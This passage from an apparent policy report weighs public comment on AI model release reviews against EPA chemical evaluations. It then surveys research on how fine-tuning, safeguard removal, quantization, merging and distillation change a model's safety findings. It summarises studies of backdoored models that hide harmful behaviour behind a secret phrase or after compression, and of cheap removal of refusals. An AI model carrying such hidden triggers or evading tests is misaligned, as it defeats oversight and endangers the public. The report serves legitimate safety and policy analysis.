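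To make an ordinary rule, an agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and lets anyone submit written data, views or arguments. It then publishes the final rule with a short explanation, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The same procedure applies when an agency amends or repeals a rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. A regulator would therefore normally have to take comments before requiring every developer to fine-tune its model for cyberattacks and test the result. It could recommend the same test in non-binding guidance without taking comments.

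The procedure for a decision about one model would depend on the licensing law. If that law required a decision "on the record" after a hearing, the regulator would have to hold something like a trial. But the Act exempts decisions based solely on tests, so a licence that depended only on test scores might not need a hearing. If the licensing law did not mention a hearing, the Act would require almost no procedure beyond promptly telling a company that its application had failed.

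Rules about military or foreign affairs are exempt from the Act's comment requirement, which might matter if the NSA wrote the tests. Courts interpret this exemption narrowly, and an agency can take comments even when it applies. But in *Vermont Yankee*, a 1978 case about nuclear power, the Supreme Court held that courts generally may not add to the procedures the Act sets for ordinary rules. To guarantee public comment on individual models, Congress would have to require it in the licensing law, as it has done for chemicals.

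### NTIA's 2024 request for comment

NTIA's report on open weights, which recommended monitoring instead of restrictions, grew out of a consultation on general policy that President Biden ordered in October 2023. NTIA published its request for comment on 26 February 2024 and gave people 30 days, until 27 March, to respond.

The notice, in the Federal Register (2024), contained nine groups of questions on definitions, risks, benefits, testing, business effects, regulation and related matters. Some were quite specific:

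- How many organisations must have a model's weights before they count as "widely available": 10,000, or a million?
- How long does it take for an open model to match a closed one?
- Which tests could help determine the risks and benefits of releasing weights?
- Can anyone regain control of weights that are already public, how reliably, and at what cost?
- Should sites such as Hugging Face host models that do not meet safety standards, and who should set the standards?

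NTIA (2024) received 332 written comments and made them public. It had told commenters to leave out confidential and proprietary information, so developers could not use this process to give the government test results they wanted to keep private.

Some comments came from specialists, including Withers, who works at CNAS, a Washington national security think tank. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) described how long open models had taken to catch up with leading closed ones, and explained why rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the delay.

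NTIA also held two public events. It wrote in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) that it had based its findings "in large part on this feedback".

The influence of the comments is clearest in the discussion of marginal risk. NTIA reported that commenters generally agreed with this approach and quoted 17 of them in a footnote, including Meta, Microsoft, civil society groups and academics. They did not all draw the same conclusion. The software company Databricks argued that developers should be free to publish even the most advanced weights. A group of AI policy specialists wanted the government to assess marginal risk and fund research on such assessments. NTIA adopted the concept but added that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another.

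The comments could not show how dangerous an unreleased model would be. Most research was on models that were already public, and NTIA warned that the evidence needed to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release. NTIA used the consultation to inform a policy recommendation, not to review or approve any company's planned release.

### How the EPA evaluates a chemical

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) takes public comments on individual risk findings. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), it decides whether a chemical already in use presents an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, without considering costs. EPA's *Risk Evaluations for Existing Chemicals under TSCA* describes the steps:

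1. Within three months of starting, EPA publishes a draft scope, which lists the hazards, exposures, uses and groups of people it expects to consider.
2. The public has at least 45 days to comment. EPA publishes the final scope within six months of starting.
3. EPA studies what harm the chemical can cause and how much of it people and the environment encounter. It combines the results in a draft evaluation with a proposed finding.
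4. Outside scientists review the draft, and the public has at least 60 days to comment on it.
5. EPA publishes the final evaluation within three years of starting. It can extend this deadline by up to six months, according to the rules reproduced by FindLaw.

The scope of an evaluation can largely determine its result. EPA has to consider a chemical's intended, known and reasonably foreseeable uses. A similar rule for open weights would cover copies fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests, because such fine-tuning is foreseeable. A developer that wanted regulators to test only the released version would have to argue for that before seeing the results.

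EPA's evaluation of 1,2-dichloroethane shows how the process works. US companies produce or import 30 to 40 billion pounds of this industrial chemical a year. The dates below come from a Federal Register notice and a summary by EPA (2026).

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| EPA makes the chemical a high priority | December 2019 |
| Draft scope | April 2020 |
| Final scope | September 2020 |
| Draft assessment of the dangers to human health | July 2024 |
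| Scientists review that assessment | September 2024 |
| Draft risk evaluation | November 2025 |
| Final risk evaluation | Spring 2026 |

EPA made changes after the comments and the scientific review. In its published response to the comments, EPA (2026) discussed by-products, the combined effects of several chemicals, accidental releases and requests for more time to comment. It did not arrange another scientific review of the 2025 draft because it saw no further scientific issues that required one.

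The final evaluation found an unreasonable risk to workers, and EPA announced that it would regulate 15 industrial and commercial uses. To restrict those uses, EPA must still write a separate rule, with another round of comments. The National Law Review describes a "long and growing queue" of chemicals waiting for such rules.

EPA also takes comments on the general procedure for these evaluations. Hatcher, Lee and Kendrick (2026), in *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, report that the agency was working on its third version since 2016. The Biden administration's version required EPA to evaluate a chemical as a whole. The new proposal would let the agency leave out particular uses, as well as exposures it considers unlikely to cause unreasonable risk. Leaving out a dangerous use can change a finding without any new evidence, so comments on the general procedure may matter more than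 comments on a single evaluation.

### Chemical deadlines and model releases

EPA took more than six years to evaluate 1,2-dichloroethane, although the deadline was about three and a half years even with the maximum extension. Such delays are common. *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the first ten chemicals EPA reviewed under the 2016 deadlines. It found that EPA finished the scopes on time but missed all but one of the later deadlines. By mid-2026 a court had ordered EPA to complete ten other evaluations by 31 December, according to The National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

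EPA's reviews of new chemicals are more like a licence to publish weights, because a company cannot start manufacturing until the agency decides. The law gives EPA 90 days to do so. From 2017 through 2022, it typically met that deadline less than 10% of the time, and on 1 June 2026 it had 571 submissions waiting.

Comment periods explain only a small part of the delay. The two minimum periods for an existing chemical add up to 105 days, less than a twentieth of the time EPA spent on 1,2-dichloroethane. The agency also needs time to read and answer the comments, but it told GAO that the main problem was a lack of staff and other resources. A model regulator with too few testers would probably miss its deadlines even without public comment.

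Even 105 days is a long time in AI. A 60-day comment period that opened when Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 would have ended on 15 August. By then Moonshot had published Kimi K3 and Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3, both stronger than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks. Comments about the best available open model would have been out of date before the deadline.

A slow review also affects existing chemicals and unreleased models differently. Companies can keep selling an existing chemical during an evaluation, and EPA leaves all current safeguards in place, but a developer that needs approval has to keep its weights private while it waits.

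### What a release docket could contain

People can comment on a decision only if they know what the regulator is considering. US agencies usually put the relevant documents in a docket, a public file for each proceeding. EPA's former list of contents for its chemical dockets, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, included the draft and final documents, official findings, a summary for non-specialists, and the studies EPA considered, with their results.

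NTIA's 2024 report recommended that the government decide which models need testing before their weights become public, and that the results be public "to the extent possible". It did not propose such a docket for each model. The table shows what a docket for Heron, the invented model, might contain. The figures are also invented.

| Part of the docket | What the public could read | What could stay confidential |
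|---|---|---|
| Intended release | The planned date, licence, download site and model sizes | Training methods that are trade secrets |
| Test methods | The attackers considered, how testers modified Heron, its tools and the number of attempts | The exact questions, and the data used to train Heron for attacks |
| Summary results | A programmer with no security training completed 40 of 100 attack tasks with Heron | Heron's harmful answers and working attack programs |
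| Baseline | The same programmer completed 38 tasks with the best open model, which the docket names | Results that another company supplied in confidence |
| Uncertainty | The difference of 2 tasks could be wrong by 6 in either direction | Details of a weakness that would help a developer cheat on the test |
| Proposed decision | Approve the release, because Heron adds fewer than the 5 tasks allowed | Secret intelligence about a particular group of attackers |

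Someone with no access to Heron could find a serious problem in this docket. The docket's best estimate is that Heron adds two tasks, but the true figure could be as high as eight, which is above the limit. The regulator would have to run more tests or explain why it accepted that uncertainty.

A docket like this would include facts that developers now often leave out, such as the rival models in Thinking Machines' comparison and OpenAI's thresholds for gpt-oss. Without these facts, outsiders cannot judge whether the results justify a release.

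The documents should also appear together. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that follows chemical regulation, called it regrettable that EPA was releasing parts of a risk evaluation separately in 2026. If a regulator published Heron's scores a month before the baseline, early commenters could not tell whether 40 tasks was a large number.

### How long to keep information secret

Some information needs protection only for a limited time. Suppose Heron finds 200 unknown flaws in widely used software. The regulator could publish the number in the docket immediately and describe the flaws after maintainers have fixed them and users have had time to install the fixes. Describing them earlier would help attackers find targets, even if the regulator then refused to approve Heron.

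Trade secrets may also lose their value. Under the chemicals law, confidentiality claims last ten years. Those made after the law was amended in 2016 began to expire in 2026. EPA warns companies in advance and publishes lists of claims that are about to expire. Ten years would be too long for most information about an AI model, but a regulator could use the same method with a shorter period.

Dangerous biological information may have to stay secret indefinitely, because people's vulnerability to a disease can't be patched the way software can. Even a summary can reveal too much if it identifies the exact step at which a model helps someone make a weapon. The regulator could publish an overall test score and give the detailed results only to people with security clearance.

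Regulators have another reason to keep test questions private. If they publish the questions, developers may include them in later training data, deliberately or by accident, and new models will score higher without becoming more capable. Regulators could publish a few old questions to show what the test is like and replace them in the test with new ones.

The developer should not have the final say over what stays secret, because it could describe an embarrassing result as hazardous. An independent official could check each omission and record the reason for it in the docket. Readers would then know whether the regulator had left out a single exploit or the results of an entire biology test.

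### What commenters could contribute

Outsiders often know things that the developer and the regulator don't. A researcher might point out that a recently published open model is stronger than the one in the baseline. A hosting company might know that Heron runs on much cheaper chips than the docket assumes, so more people could use it. Hospital IT staff could explain that they need three months to install an important update, not two weeks.

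METR's confidential review led OpenAI to improve some of its tests of gpt-oss. Someone with a detailed public description of those tests might have noticed some of the same problems.

Commenters can also describe the benefits of a release. For example, a clinic that cannot send patient records to an outside company could explain why it needs a model it can run itself. Risk tests do not measure these benefits, but a regulator may have to consider them when deciding whether to approve a release.

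Publishing a docket would help some people who never comment. A volunteer who maintains a small software project is unlikely to get early access to a model, but a public notice would at least give them time to prepare.

### Delay, campaigns and hidden evidence

A comment period would use up much of the time available for a review. If a regulator finished its tests in 22 days, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, a 30-day comment period would bring the total to 52 days, already longer than the 45 days in Senator Warner's bill. A 14-day comment period would leave nine days to consider the comments and make a decision. If the regulator received 332 comments, as NTIA did, it would have to read about 37 a day.

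A short comment period is also more likely to miss important evidence. According to MacCarthy, Meta launched its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026 and disclosed on 5 August that the model had altered another company's systems. A 14-day comment period starting at launch would have ended before the disclosure, while a 30-day period would have ended three days after it.

Organised groups can respond quickly and may have a financial interest in the decision. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion of open models from US testing partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. Companies are entitled to make their case, and their technical evidence may be good. But a regulator should not judge a position by how many comments support it, because people who might be harmed by an attack years later are much less likely to comment than a company whose product launch depends on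 the decision.

Mass comments are an old problem for US agencies. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States made recommendations on managing mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. AI makes it easy to write thousands of letters that make the same argument in different words. A regulator could answer each distinct argument once, however many people submit it, and ask for verifiable evidence.

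Secret evidence is harder for the public to challenge. If the docket names Heron's rivals, a commenter can argue that the regulator chose the wrong baseline. But a commenter who can't see the questions or Heron's answers can't show that the testers marked a correct answer wrong. The public also can't comment usefully on the methods in the White House's 2026 framework while it remains unpublished. A comment period held under these conditions could make a decision look more closely scrutinized than it was.

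### Expert panels and other forms of comment

A regulator of AI models could let the public comment on the questions for a panel of experts with security clearance, then give the panel the weights and full test results in private. The panel would publish its conclusion and any disagreements. EPA held a public meeting about the questions for its scientific advisory committee before the committee met in August 2026 to review drafts on five chemicals.

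The main difficulty would be finding people who understand both AI and the relevant danger but do not depend on the developers for work. The panel would also need to be free to publish its conclusions without a developer's permission, a right METR lacked.

A regulator could instead take comments only on its methods, perhaps twice a year, and then apply them to each new model without further consultation. Individual reviews would not have to wait for comments, and the public would not need access to confidential results. But commenters could not point out that the usual method was unsuitable for a particular model. For example, a standard set of hacking and biology questions might miss the dangers of a small model designed only to work with proteins. The regulator would also need to revise its methods between consultations if somebody discovered a much better way to fine-tune models for attacks.

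Public comment after a provisional decision would work well only if the weights stayed private in the meantime. Suppose the regulator provisionally approved Heron but allowed only a hosted service for the first six weeks. It could take comments for 30 days and spend the other 12 considering them, while defenders used the hosted model. If a comment revealed a serious mistake, the regulator could still stop the release of the weights. The comment could help only with decisions about later models if the weights had already been published.

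## Does a finding still hold after the weights are modified?

Many users of open-weight models run modified copies that nobody tested before the release. Whether a finding holds for such a copy depends on how the weights were changed and what the finding is about.

Some findings concern refusals, such as "Heron turns down 95% of requests for help with a crime". Others concern knowledge, which testers usually measure with multiple-choice questions, or skills, such as attacking a simulated company network. Refusals are the easiest to change. Fine-tuning can remove nearly all of them and leave the model's knowledge almost intact. The main studies of modified models rarely measure dangerous skills.

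If a modified copy of Heron is worse at hacking than the original, nobody is any safer, because an attacker can still download the original. Modification is therefore mainly a problem for reassuring findings, such as "Heron cannot do this" or "Heron refuses to do this".

### Ordinary fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model keeps its safeguards when someone fine-tunes it for an innocent purpose. They used Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let its customers fine-tune. They wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 categories of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

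Qi and colleagues then trained the models on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers, going through each collection once. They used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst score, 5.

| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
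| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Harmful answers became much more common in every case, although nothing in the training data was meant to weaken the safeguards. Qi and colleagues suggest this may happen because a model forgets part of its safety training while it learns something else, or because training it to be more helpful conflicts with its training to refuse.

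Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more likely than others to get harmful answers after fine-tuning. A single overall refusal rate could therefore hide a large drop in refusals in one of these categories. Mixing examples of good refusals into the training data only partly reduced the damage. For GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on Alpaca, it lowered the rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7% at best, still more than three times the rate before fine-tuning.

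Newer models have the same weakness. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters and scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. After harmless fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35. For each model and method, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 training set-ups and reported the most harmful result that preserved the model's general abilities, so a company that fine-tunes a model once would often do less damage.

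*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which training on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safeguards. According to research summarised in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), two data sets of the same size can have different effects, depending on which examples they contain. The paper also cites evidence that fine-tuning on one narrow task can make a model misbehave on unrelated ones. A company that retests only the task it trained for could miss that misbehaviour.

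Ordinary quality checks may also miss a loss of safeguards. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, found that harmless fine-tuning often brought back harmful outputs while image quality stayed the same or improved. Tse and colleagues class this loss as an accident risk because it can happen without malicious intent.

Knowledge and general abilities survive ordinary fine-tuning much better than refusals do. Qi and colleagues report that their fine-tuned models remained competent at harmless tasks. Skills are harder to predict, because companies often fine-tune a model to change them. Cursor trained Composer 2 to be better at programming than Kimi K2.5, so a finding that K2.5 could not complete some programming task might be false for Composer 2. The same might be true of a finding about hacking, which also involves writing code.

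None of these studies identifies an amount of ordinary fine-tuning that reliably leaves refusals unchanged.

### Fine-tuning to remove safeguards

Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can remove far more of them. In the 2023 study, training on a small set of harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-scoring answers from 1.8% to 91.8%. After another training run, which cost less than $0.20, the model would answer nearly any harmful request.

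Three years later, Hossain and colleagues could still make every model they tested comply with harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Under that limit, the most successful attack on each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 on their 0-to-1 scale. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In preliminary tests, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93.

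Without the limit on lost ability, the results can overstate the danger. When Hossain and colleagues selected only for harmful answers, one method cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. That model would look very dangerous in a test of refusals but probably be much less useful to a criminal. A tester who removes the refusals therefore needs to measure knowledge and skills again on the same modified copy.

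Even a direct test of a modified model can fail if the person who modified it wants to deceive the testers. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of the harmful requests they tested. When the requests contained a secret phrase, the rate was 63.3%. A tester who did not know the phrase would have concluded that the safeguards were working.

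### The gap between safeguarded and stripped models

Once the refusals are gone, the danger depends on what the model knows and can do. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how this changes with the size of the model. They define the safety gap as the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. To estimate that capability, they multiply two results:

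effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless but test knowledge related to weapons and attacks. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Dombrowski and colleagues wrote a separate set of requests to measure compliance, including 283 about biological weapons.

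The main study tested five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. But the original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while those with safeguards removed answered up to 95%.

Suppose that removing the safeguards raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model. The two models look almost equally safe with the safeguards on, at about 0.03 effective capability for the smallest and 0.04 for the largest. Without them, the smallest model's effective capability would rise by about 0.49, to 0.52, and the largest model's by about 0.77, to 0.81, because the larger model has more knowledge.

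The measured results followed this pattern. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, although the 70-billion-parameter model refused less often and scored higher. The stripped models' scores rose with size. Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters showed the same trend.

The score is only a rough measure of danger. A model that complied with every request could score almost 0.25 by guessing at random on the four-choice questions. Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones on related subjects, in which case their method would overestimate the danger. Their study covers two families of models and does not measure whether a model can carry out an attack.

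Removing the safeguards can also have side effects that knowledge tests miss. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. A method that edits the weights without further training caused little or no such loss. So a finding that removing the safeguards ruins the model would hold only for the removal method tested.

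### Why durability tests can mislead

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method meant to make a model unlearn knowledge about weapons and then keep it from relearning that knowledge. The paper described TAR as the first method to remain robust under the rigorous tests the paper considered. The developers reported that TAR could withstand up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the weights once.

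In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and a similar method called RepNoise. They repeated three of TAR's original tests with the released model and the official code, running each five times with different random choices during training. The model initially scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions, no better than guessing. In all three tests, its highest score after fine-tuning was above 60%, close to its score before its developers applied TAR.

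The originally reported scores fell within the range of the new ones, so the developers had not reported false results, but they had repeated the tests too few times to see how much the outcome varied. The tests of RepNoise had the same problem. RepNoise's developers reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues varied the order of those examples, the protected model sometimes became almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

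A test's format can also make a model appear to lack knowledge it has. An early version of the TAR model scored near 25% in the standard question format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%. The finding that this model lacked the knowledge was therefore wrong even before anyone modified its weights.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether the protected models had lost the information. They fine-tuned the TAR model on biology text that its developers had wanted it to remember. This text should not have taught it anything about weapons, but its score on the weapons-related questions largely recovered. RepNoise lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, so the models had apparently kept the information.

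A long list of attacks can make a safeguard look better tested than it is. TAR's biology tests included 28 attacks, but 20 of them used the same basic approach on the same data with different settings. The main results gave the average across all 28, but the worst result is more informative for a safeguard meant to stop attackers.

*TamperBench* suggests that these problems are common. Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences, including TAR, on three models, and most had little effect against malicious fine-tuning. TAR's developers released a defended version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

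Some defences worked against a weaker attack, in which Hossain and colleagues limited fine-tuning to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful. With adjusted settings, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B. After full-strength fine-tuning, the score was at least 0.82 with every defence in this comparison. Booster might therefore protect against somebody who accidentally includes a little harmful material in a short training run, but not against a determined attacker.

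Casper and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, a defence can only increase the amount of fine-tuning and data an attack requires, and a durability finding needs to include the size of that increase.

### Fine-tuning that adds knowledge or skills

A developer can make dangerous information harder for a model to learn later by leaving it out of the original training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some and left it in for a comparison model.

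The filter first searched each document for terms associated with dangerous biology. In some versions, a small AI model then classified each flagged document as one to keep or remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the language model. The stricter version removed 8.42% of the documents from the main training stage and 9.36% from a shorter final stage.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on two edited versions of WMDP's biology questions, because a model could often find the right answer in the original without knowing any biology. For example, always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%. In the harder version, the model had to judge each possible answer separately instead of comparing all four. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on this version and showed no apparent loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

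The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing information by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted this training. Earlier methods that added safeguards after the main training had withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid a competing safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

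This is one of the few findings about a modified model reported with a limit on the attacker's training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is fairly low, since someone who can train a model for 100 steps can probably train it for several thousand. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, far less computing than OpenAI assumed an attacker could use in its worst-case test of gpt-oss.

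Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. WMDP's data and questions cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to collect. But once someone had collected and shared such a data set, the next attacker would need only the computing power.

Filtering did not protect the models against information supplied while they were in use. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

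An AI agent with a search tool could find such passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could also read them, so the model might add little. That seems right for simple facts, but less so if the model can combine information from many papers that the user could not understand.

Filtering also works better for some kinds of finding than for others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that removing whole scientific or engineering fields from the training data can keep a model from acquiring technical knowledge. Filtering has not reliably removed knowledge of more specialised scientific topics, or general tendencies such as producing toxic text and complying with harmful requests. It was also ineffective in an experiment with gpt-oss, perhaps because of how OpenAI filtered the data. It is unclear whether filtering could limit hacking, because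 attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* tested the models' knowledge, not their ability to plan an experiment or use laboratory software. The models were also small and had not been trained as chat assistants. The best evidence on skills comes from Wallace and colleagues, who trained gpt-oss on hacking puzzles without clearly improving its score. That single experiment does not show how much training another model would need to gain a new skill.

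### Compression to lower precision

Developers and users often compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight less precisely. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of 16 values, which makes the file about a quarter of its original size. The person who compresses the model may not intend to change its behaviour.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared compressed copies of three small chat models with the originals. The 8-bit copies showed no significant change in the overall rate of harmful answers. In one test, their rates differed from the originals' by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. But the answers to 3 to 10% of the requests were classified differently, and the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out. A tester who checked only a few requests could easily mistake these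 changes for a real effect.

The 4-bit copies behaved less predictably:

- **Qwen2.5-3B** became less safe in a test in which Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant answer. An AI judge found harmful content in 24.2% of the 4-bit copy's answers, up from 18.0% for the original. Kaya's own labels suggested a larger but very uncertain increase of 19 points.
- **Llama-3.2-3B** became more cautious. It complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm.
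- **Qwen3-4B** showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then changed the original weights randomly by the same amount. The effects of these random changes averaged close to zero, which suggests that the shifts came from the particular way the compression rounded the weights. Another 4-bit method, Q4_K_M, produced no shift in Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B. So knowing that a copy is 4-bit isn't enough to predict whether it will refuse the same requests as the original.

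*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reported larger losses in a comparison of 51 combinations of models and formats. The six models had up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten combinations, the usual measures of text quality stayed roughly the same or improved while the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points even though its main quality score rose by 8.

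Two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, accounted for seven of the ten dangerous results. Milder compression, to between 5 and 8 bits, changed refusal rates by less than 3 points, as scored by an AI judge.

The two studies found opposite changes in Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that refusal rates for harmful requests were 21 to 23 points lower in AWQ and GPTQ copies, while Kaya found that a 4-bit copy made with another method complied with fewer jailbreak prompts. Both results may be correct, because the studies used different requests and compression methods. Research reviewed in *Silent Alarm* (2026) also found that compression can weaken or strengthen refusals.

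Kadadekar proposes a first check that needs few resources and looks for changes in how a model words its refusals. It flagged all ten of the dangerous combinations, but Kadadekar had designed and calibrated it on the same data. It would need testing on other models before anybody could use it to decide which copies to examine more closely.

Mild compression probably preserves most of a model's knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues removed the safeguards from an 8-bit copy of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, and its accuracy still fitted the trend of accuracy rising with model size. Neither Kaya nor Kadadekar tested dangerous skills. Compression could harm a model's performance more in a long cyberattack than in a short answer, because one bad decision can spoil the rest of the attack.

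An attacker can also use compression to hide a problem. Kaya cites experiments in which researchers built models that behaved harmlessly at full precision but misbehaved after compression. An accurate test of such a model's original weights would falsely reassure users of the compressed copy.

### Merging and distillation

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. Somebody might merge a model that is good at biology with one that is good at programming. Each parent model may have risk findings, but testers cannot tell from these which refusals or skills the merged model will have. It might combine abilities that testers had never seen together in one model, or lose some that both parents had.

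The large studies of tampering provide little help with merging. Hossain and colleagues' main experiments use nine methods and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* uses two, but none of these is merging. Their results therefore don't establish a range within which a finding about refusals, knowledge or skills would still hold after a merge. Even if both parent models refuse nearly all requests for help with weapons, the merged model would need a new test of those refusals.

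In distillation, a developer trains a new model, called the student, on the original model's outputs, and the student might not use any of the original's weights. What the student learns from the original depends on which outputs the developer selects and on what the student already knows. A student trained only on answers about cooking might learn little about hacking, even if the original is very good at it. A finding that the original can do something is therefore weak evidence that the student can.

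Careful selection of training data may keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers used distillation with filtered data to suppress particular abilities. The student models had no more than 500 million parameters, and the researchers tested them against at most 500 steps of fine-tuning. The demonstration is useful, but its models were thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3.

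However, checking the outputs may not be enough. *Safety Offset Learning* cites evidence that a model can pass on behavioural traits through training data that seems unrelated to them. A student could therefore acquire an unwanted trait even if every example looked harmless. Neither result shows whether a student will keep the original's refusals or acquire its skill at complicated attacks.

### Findings with a measured range

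Qi and colleagues compare durable safeguards to safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. A buyer knows what the testers tried and for how long, although someone may still be able to open the safe. A few findings about modified models come close to this standard.

| Finding | Range tested | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
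| Filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models substantially resist learning about biological threats (O'Brien and colleagues) | 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning | Information supplied in the prompt; longer training; larger models |
| Qwen3-8B with the Booster defence gives few harmful answers (Hossain and colleagues) | 64 steps, with 2% harmful data | Full-strength malicious fine-tuning |
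| 8-bit compression does not significantly change the rate of harmful answers (Kaya) | Three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters | Much larger models; dangerous skills |
| Compression to between 5 and 8 bits changes refusal rates by less than 3 points (Kadadekar) | Six models with up to about 7 billion parameters | Other compression methods; much larger models |

All four ranges come from small models, and none covers a dangerous skill. The ranges also describe what the researchers tried, not the point at which a safeguard fails. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 10,000 steps, so their result doesn't show what would happen at 20,000. A different attack could also succeed within the range, as attacks did in the repeated tests of TAR.

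A model that has dangerous knowledge will probably still have it after someone removes its refusals, as the Llama and Qwen models in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* did. A finding that a model lacks such knowledge is much less reliable, unless the developer kept the information out of the training data and tested how much fine-tuning it would take to teach it to the model.

An ordinary refusal finding has no comparable range of fine-tuning over which it can be expected to hold. "Heron refuses 95% of harmful requests" describes the released weights and may be false after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Findings about skills have only slightly more support, because the hacking experiment with gpt-oss tested only one training programme. These studies give no limit that a testing body could state for merged models or for large models made by distillation.

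## Does a finding hold when the same weights are deployed differently?

A company can change what an open-weight model does without changing its weights, by connecting it to new tools, letting it work longer on each task, or giving it to different users. A finding that the model can do something usually still holds if the new deployment gives it at least as much support as the test did, but a finding that it cannot may fail if the deployment gives it more. Risk findings are harder to reuse than capability findings, because risk also depends on who is attacking, which defences they face and what they could damage.

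### Harness and tools

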